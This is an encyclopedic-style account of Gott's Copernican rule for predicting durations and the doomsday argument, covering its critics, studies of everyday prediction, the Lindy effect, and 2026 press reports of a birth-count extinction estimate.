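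The figure is not really a deadline, because the date changes with the year in which the estimate is made. Counting from 2006, 45 years ends in 2051, but counting from 2007, 46 years ends in 2053. Each year that spaceflight continues makes the date two years later. In 2026, when spaceflight is 65 years old, the date is 2091. The rule gives a 50% chance that spaceflight will end before each of these dates, so a colony might come too late even if it met the deadline, or still be possible long afterwards.

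The blog Centauri Dreams reported Tierney's gloomy joke that a typical civilization works all this out, realizes it is 95% certain to go extinct unless it does something like colonize other planets, and goes extinct anyway. The joke is wrong about Gott's 95%, which is not the probability that we will die out if we stay on Earth.

On his blog, Tierney quoted the philosopher Bradley Monton, who agreed that self-sufficient colonies should be a major priority. Monton reasoned that technology is young and, without other evidence, we should expect it not to last very long. But he told readers not to be fatalistic, since we can improve our chances, for example by securing nuclear weapons and preventing pandemics. He had changed his mind since writing *Gott's Doomsday Argument* with Roush. In January 2005 he added a note to the paper's online record, calling Gott's argument "mostly right" when no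 other information is available.

In a later paper, Monton and Brian Kierland defended Gott's central insight but found problems with some of the details, a more cautious position than Tierney's readers might have guessed. In their example, one geyser has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years. Gott's rule gives the first eruption between 15 seconds and six and a half hours more, and the second between three months and 390 years more. But the visitor in the example knows nothing about geysers, whereas people who wonder about the future of spaceflight know a good deal about it.

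The economist John Quiggin (2007), in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans*, objected on those grounds. NASA and its competitors had scheduled missions for years ahead, which made a very early end much less likely than the rule implied. If you were sure in 2007 that flights would continue for at least ten more years, but otherwise kept Gott's assumptions, the even-odds point behind Tierney's deadline would move from 46 years to 66. Quiggin also pointed out that statisticians already had methods for this type of problem. Labour economists, for instance, estimate how long unemployment lasts using data on people who are still unemployed.

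The philosopher Weatherson had attacked the formula itself on the day the column appeared. Suppose play A has been running for 20 weeks and play B for 10. The rule gives B a 1/2 chance of running for another 10 weeks. But the statement "A and B are both running" has also been true for 10 weeks, so the rule gives it a 1/2 chance of staying true for another 10. So if B is still running after those 10 weeks, A is certain to be running too. This is absurd, because the rule gives A on its own only a 2/3 chance of lasting that long.

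One commenter replied that you can apply the rule to each play but not to the combination. If the plays are independent, the chance that both survive is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. This removes the contradiction, but it means the rule doesn't work for everything that has an age, and the Copernican principle alone doesn't determine where it applies. That is a serious problem for a universal formula but a smaller one for Gott's claim about spaceflight, which he could defend with a vague prior for that one case.

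The most practical criticism came from the space community. *Diversifying our planetary portfolio*, in The Space Review, accepted that survival is a strong reason for eventual colonization but called Gott's idea an interesting conversation piece and not much more. It slightly misread the rule, taking 46 years as the most probable remaining life of human spaceflight, when the rule gave only even odds that spaceflight would last at least that long. Its main objection was that a colony able to survive without Earth would have to make everything it needs, including replacement machinery, while factories on Earth depend on suppliers all over the world. Someone would have to shrink that system until a small group could run it, perhaps with 3D printers that can copy themselves.

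This objection concerns the weakest part of Gott's plan. In *Why humans must leave Earth* (*New Scientist*, September 2007), he described O'Neill's 50 tons per person as enough for a sealed biosphere that recycles air and water. That would keep eight people alive, but it doesn't include the industry they would need if supplies stopped, which is the situation Gott was planning for. His comparison of 501 tons with 1,808 shows that the rockets had enough capacity for a small base, but not that the base could support itself.

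The blog julesandjames (2007) dismissed the argument that November as a rehash of the doomsday argument. Its writer did the calculation by counting births, with about 60 billion people born so far, and got a 2.5% chance that humans will be extinct within a few decades. Gott's count of years gives the same 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years. The danger therefore looks far more urgent if one counts people instead of years.

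### Talks after 2007

Gott had already presented the argument in November 1998 at a Royal Society of Canada symposium, which published his paper as *The Copernican principle and human survivability* (1999). He made it again at the IdeaFestival in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2008. According to Wayne Hall's account in Centauri Dreams' *A Copernican Space Imperative* (2008), he told the audience that ours is probably one of the larger and more successful civilizations in the universe. The reasoning is the same as for supermarket queues, since most observers belong to large civilizations. Any others may still be on their home planets or may have died out after giving up on space. He also argued that a country that spends billions on defence should count a permanent move into space as part of that defence.

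The US government cancelled Ares V in 2010, and the last space shuttle flew in July 2011. That month David Appell, in *Is this the end of our space-faring days?* (2011), recalled Gott's estimate that human spaceflight had an even chance of ending within 45 years. Appell thought the 1993 paper drew sweeping conclusions from seemingly nothing, but that Gott might be right. In 2012 Centauri Dreams cited Gott as a reminder that nothing guarantees continued growth, though its writer expected humans to spread through the Solar System eventually.

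*Welcome to the Universe* (2016), which Gott wrote with Neil deGrasse Tyson and Michael Strauss, grew out of the introductory astrophysics course that the three had taught at Princeton for students outside the sciences. In the last chapter, "Our Future in the Universe", Gott explained the rule to a new audience and argued once more for colonizing space.

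## Later use by forecasters, rationalist writers and the press

Gott's formula has also come into use as a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has, if nothing else is known about it. This is the formula's even-odds case, and it is easier to remember than a factor of 39. Caves wanted to bet against this version because a single best guess is much more likely to be wrong than a very wide range.

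### Retellings on decision-making sites

Farnam Street based its post about the rule almost entirely on Ferris's *New Yorker* article. It corrected the article's mistake about the Berlin Wall and repeated Ferris's admission that the predictions are broad. But it left out Caves and every other critic, so it didn't tell readers when the rule fails.

Decision Science News' *Gott's Principle* warned readers that the inference works only in certain domains and not on human lives, but its arithmetic was less careful. The post supposed that Gott saw the Berlin Wall either 5% or 95% of the way through its life, which gives the wall between five months and 152 years more. The span between those points covers 90% of the wall's life, but the post called the result a 95% interval. It also described the predictions for the 44 shows as about 95% correct, although Gott had reported no misses. The writer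 seems to have given the success rate that the rule predicts instead of the one Gott observed.

When Tierney's column appeared in 2007, the prediction-market blog Midas Oracle gave the correct formula and warned in the same sentence that the assumption behind it was "often not realistic".

### Films, pharaohs and cakes

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) studied how people make such guesses without being taught a formula. They gave each of 350 undergraduates a few short scenarios, which each supplied one number and asked for a total. The scenarios included a film that had taken $10 million so far, a cake that had been in the oven for 35 minutes, and a pharaoh who had ruled for 11 years. The researchers varied the number from student to student to see how the typical guess changed as the number grew. They asked for intuitive guesses and told the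 students not to make complicated calculations.

They then compared the median guesses with those of a Bayesian model. Like Gott's Bayesian version, the model assumes that you are equally likely to come across a thing at any point in its total duration. But its prior comes from data on things of that kind, such as 5,302 film grosses and 126 reigns. The model's best guess T* is the total that the true figure is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. For a thing now at t, two common kinds of prior give simple answers:

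If w(T) ∝ 1/T^γ (a power law), then T* = 2^(1/γ) × t.

If w(T) ∝ T × e^(−T/β) (an Erlang distribution), then T* = t + β ln 2.

Film grosses follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. The data give a multiplier of about 1.5, so a film that has taken $40 million should end up with about $60 million. Gott's rule is the power law with γ = 1, which doubles the amount so far and predicts $80 million. Pharaohs' reigns roughly follow an Erlang distribution, so the best guess adds the same number of years however long the pharaoh has ruled. Human lifespans cluster around an average of about 75, so the best guess stays near 75 for a young man and is only a little above his present age for an old one.

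The students' guesses for lifespans, film grosses, film running times, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives were indistinguishable from the model's. Their guesses for pharaohs' reigns followed the right pattern but were too high. In a follow-up, 35 students put a typical reign at 30 years, about twice what the records imply. The researchers dropped a question about the length of marriages because 52% of the students answered "forever".

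Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people do not apply one vague prior to everything, and cited Gott's papers as examples of doing so. This is good evidence about how people predict familiar things, but weaker evidence about intelligent species, for which nobody has any data.

The claim that the guesses are optimal is more open to doubt. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, criticized post hoc practices in this kind of research. The question about waiting on hold is especially open to this criticism. Experts disagreed about the true distribution of waiting times, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the prior that best fitted the students' answers, which can't show that the answers were right. Their model also leaves out the factor Caves added to account for finding a thing in progress. If your chance of hearing about a film is proportional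 to what it will earn, the multiplier rises from 1.5 to about 2.7, which means the students guessed too low.

### Gott's rule against a base rate

The pharaohs' reigns show how a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar cases, can improve a prediction. For a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, Gott's rule gives a probability of 11/(11 + x) of ruling for at least x more years. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's fit to the 126 reigns, with β = 9.34, gives e^(−x/9.34).

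| Pharaoh after 11 years | Gott's rule | Base rate from 126 reigns |
|---|---|---|
| Reign ends within a year | 8% | 10% |
| Lasts at least another 11 years | 50% | 31% |
| Lasts at least another 50 years | 18% | 0.5% |
| 95% range for the years remaining | 3.4 months to 429 years | 2.8 months to 34 years |

The two forecasts are nearly the same for the coming year, so a forecaster who used Gott's rule for short-term questions would lose little accuracy. They differ greatly for the distant future because Gott's rule doesn't account for how long a reign can last.

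Griffiths took this lesson to a wide audience in *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), written with Brian Christian. In the passages collected in FoAM's reading notes of the same title, the two compare everyday guesses to Gott's at the Berlin Wall and explain that his Copernican prediction is what Bayes's rule gives under an uninformative prior, one that assumes as little as possible. They advise multiplying for power laws, using the average for things that cluster around it, and adding a constant for Erlang distributions. They also warn that "good predictions require good priors", which is close to Caves's main objection.

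They write that, unless we know better, we can expect to have arrived "precisely halfway" through a thing's duration, but on Gott's assumption we are no more likely to arrive halfway through than at any other point. We are equally likely to arrive before or after halfway, and a reader who remembers only to double a thing's age so far will forget how wide the range around that estimate is.

### Forecasting and the Lindy effect

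In forecasting tournaments, people put probabilities on many questions, often with little time for each. *statistics for lazy people part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, teaches the delta-t argument as mental arithmetic for this purpose, to get quick and approximately correct answers. Other users of the forum recommend the rule as a prior, to be adjusted as soon as the forecaster knows something specific. This use is more modest than the one Ferris described to his readers, and Caves's objections weaken it less.

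Forecasters also have a much older tool. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a run of n successes, such as n sunrises, with an unknown but fixed chance of failure each time. If every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the run ends at the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Gott's rule gives a thing n years old a probability of 1/(n + 1) of ending within a year. For an institution aged 98, counting each year as a trial, Laplace's rule gives 1/100 and Gott's gives 1/99.

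Popular writers often merge Gott's rule with the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the effect in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians at Lindy's, a delicatessen, and Nassim Taleb developed the idea in his book *Antifragile* (2012). Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains why the two ideas are so close. A data-science blog post, *The Copernican Principle And How To Use Statistics*, argues that a company as old as Caterpillar must be doing something right. That may be true, but Gott's argument uses only the timing of the observer's visit and does not depend on how well a company is run.

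The two ideas can also give different numbers. Mandelbrot's version sets a thing's average remaining life equal to its age. If that holds at every age, a book that has been in print for 40 years has a 25% chance of staying in print for another 40. Gott's rule puts the chance at 50%, because it sets the median remaining life equal to the age, and the average remaining life is then infinite. Ord shows that the two statements can't both be true of the same thing, and that people who cite the effect need to decide which they mean.

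His main result concerns things that do not become more durable at all. Suppose a thing faces a constant risk of ending, k, and all you know is that k lies somewhere between zero and a maximum K, with every value equally likely. Averaging over those values gives the probability that it lasts at least to age t:

Π(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt) ≈ 1/(Kt) when Kt is large.

The estimated risk falls as 1/t, the pattern that Caves had shown Gott's rule requires. In Ord's model the real risk stays constant, but the estimate falls because each year of survival makes high values of k less likely.

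The model supports the rule only under certain conditions. If you know the risk is above some minimum, however small, the Lindy effect eventually fades. It also disappears if the risk rises exponentially with age, as it does for humans in later life, which may be why human lifespans don't show it. Once you have seen a mortality table built from millions of lives, one person's survival to a given age barely changes your estimate.

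*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a post on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning better, gives a less favorable assessment. It tests several versions of the effect and finds that the most successful was right during only 40% of a thing's lifetime and failed in the year the thing became obsolete. Any rule that always predicts more time must fail at the end. The 40% figure depends on how precise the prediction has to be. A prediction that a thing will last at least another quarter of its present age is right for the first 80% of any lifetime.

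*The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), a joke version, counts 44 mentions of the doomsday argument on LessWrong in 16 years and predicts between one and 1,716 more, the last of them by 2649. It applies the argument to itself, as the physicists' newsletter did in 1993, but uses the correct factor of 39. Counting years instead of mentions would give the same final date, because the calculation assumes that mentions will continue at their average past rate. Human births have not occurred at a steady rate, so counting births instead of years gives very different predictions about how long the species will last.

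### Counting births instead of years

William Poundstone's popular book *The Doomsday Calculation* (2019) brought the birth count back into the news. About 100 billion people had been born, and another 100 billion would take roughly 760 years at 130 million births a year. That gives humans an even chance of dying out within 760 years. BroBible's *Expert Predicts The Human Race Will Become Extinct* turned the even chance into a prediction that extinction would come within that time. The article also reported that Gott in 1993 had given humans between 12 and 18,000 more years at 95% confidence. That range, which Gott calculated by counting births, is far shorter than his better-known one.

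On 16 June 2026 *Scientific American* published a similar calculation by Manon Bischoff. Bischoff (2026), in *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, does not name Gott. She credits Carter's work of 1983 and attributes the predictions to mathematicians, though Carter, like Gott, is an astrophysicist. The calculation is nevertheless Gott's rule applied to people instead of years. About 117 billion people have been born so far. If there is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5% of all humans, there is a 95% chance that the total will be less than 20 × 117 billion, or 2.34 trillion. Subtracting the people already born leaves 19 × 117 billion, and so

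19 × 117 billion ÷ 130 million births a year = 17,100 years.

The multiplier is 19 instead of 39 because the calculation puts the whole 5% chance of error at the beginning of human history, whereas Gott split it between the beginning and the end.

Bischoff correctly describes 17,100 years as a maximum in the opening, but the headline makes it look like the expected date. The same reasoning gives an even chance that humans will be gone within 900 years (117 billion births ÷ 130 million births a year), so a reader who accepted the argument should have been much more worried than the headline suggested. The 17,100-year limit also assumes a constant birth rate, and would double to 34,200 years if births fell to 65 million a year.

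If years are counted instead of births, the same one-sided limit is 19 × 200,000, or 3.8 million years. Counting births gives a shorter limit entirely because the birth rate has risen. The 117 billion births over the past 200,000 years average 585,000 a year, and the present rate is about 222 times higher. At the present rate, humans would reach a fixed ceiling on future births in about 17,100 years, rather than the 3.8 million it would take at the average rate. If the birth rate dropped to its long-run average, the two methods would agree.

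The Copernican principle leaves open whether to treat yourself as a random person or as living in a random year. You can't do both, because far more people are born in some years than in others.

A second Scientific American article, *Can math predict the end of humanity?*, does name Gott. It gives a 50% chance that the last human will be born between 295 and 2,659 years from now, and cites the Berlin Wall and the 44 Broadway shows as support. But Gott tested his rule on those shows by counting days, so their closing dates are no evidence for counting people when forecasting the end of a species.

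The article is fairer than most to the critics and sets out four objections. One is that the limit changes if you count Neanderthals or future cyborgs as people. Another is that an early human who used the argument would have expected extinction far too soon, although by the argument's own arithmetic only the first 5% of people make that mistake at the 95% level. The article also correctly points out that a birth rank can't cause an extinction, but something can be evidence of an event without causing it.

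The remaining objection relies on the self-indication assumption, which holds that your existence is evidence for a universe with many people in it. The assumption works like Caves's extra factor for things found in progress. If a population ten times larger is ten times more likely to include you, this exactly cancels the doomsday argument's shift toward a smaller population.

Newspapers and websites in several countries reported Bischoff's figure within days. On the Greek site iefimerida, the headline of Καϊσερλίδης (2026), *Επιστήμονες προβλέπουν πότε θα έλθει το τέλος της ανθρωπότητας*, mentioned a theory that gives humanity a 95% chance of extinction but left out the time limit, without which the percentage means very little. In Israel, the headline of Walla's *נוסחת יום הדין* (2026) said that mathematicians had calculated the exact date, though the summary called the calculation controversial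 and mentioned that scientists reject it. A Russian article, Antipov's *У человечества осталось 17 100 лет* (2026), was more careful. It worked through the arithmetic, told readers to treat the result as a statistical estimate and not a date, and explained the problem of whom to count.

On 20 June *When will humans go extinct?* (2026), in Pakistan's The News International, presented the figure as the result of a "new study" with "95% accuracy". The report got the calculation right and said that many scientists reject it, but the "new study" was a newsletter column by Bischoff about an argument more than forty years old. The next day ARY News' *When will humans go extinct?* (2026) repeated the headline and opening paragraphs.
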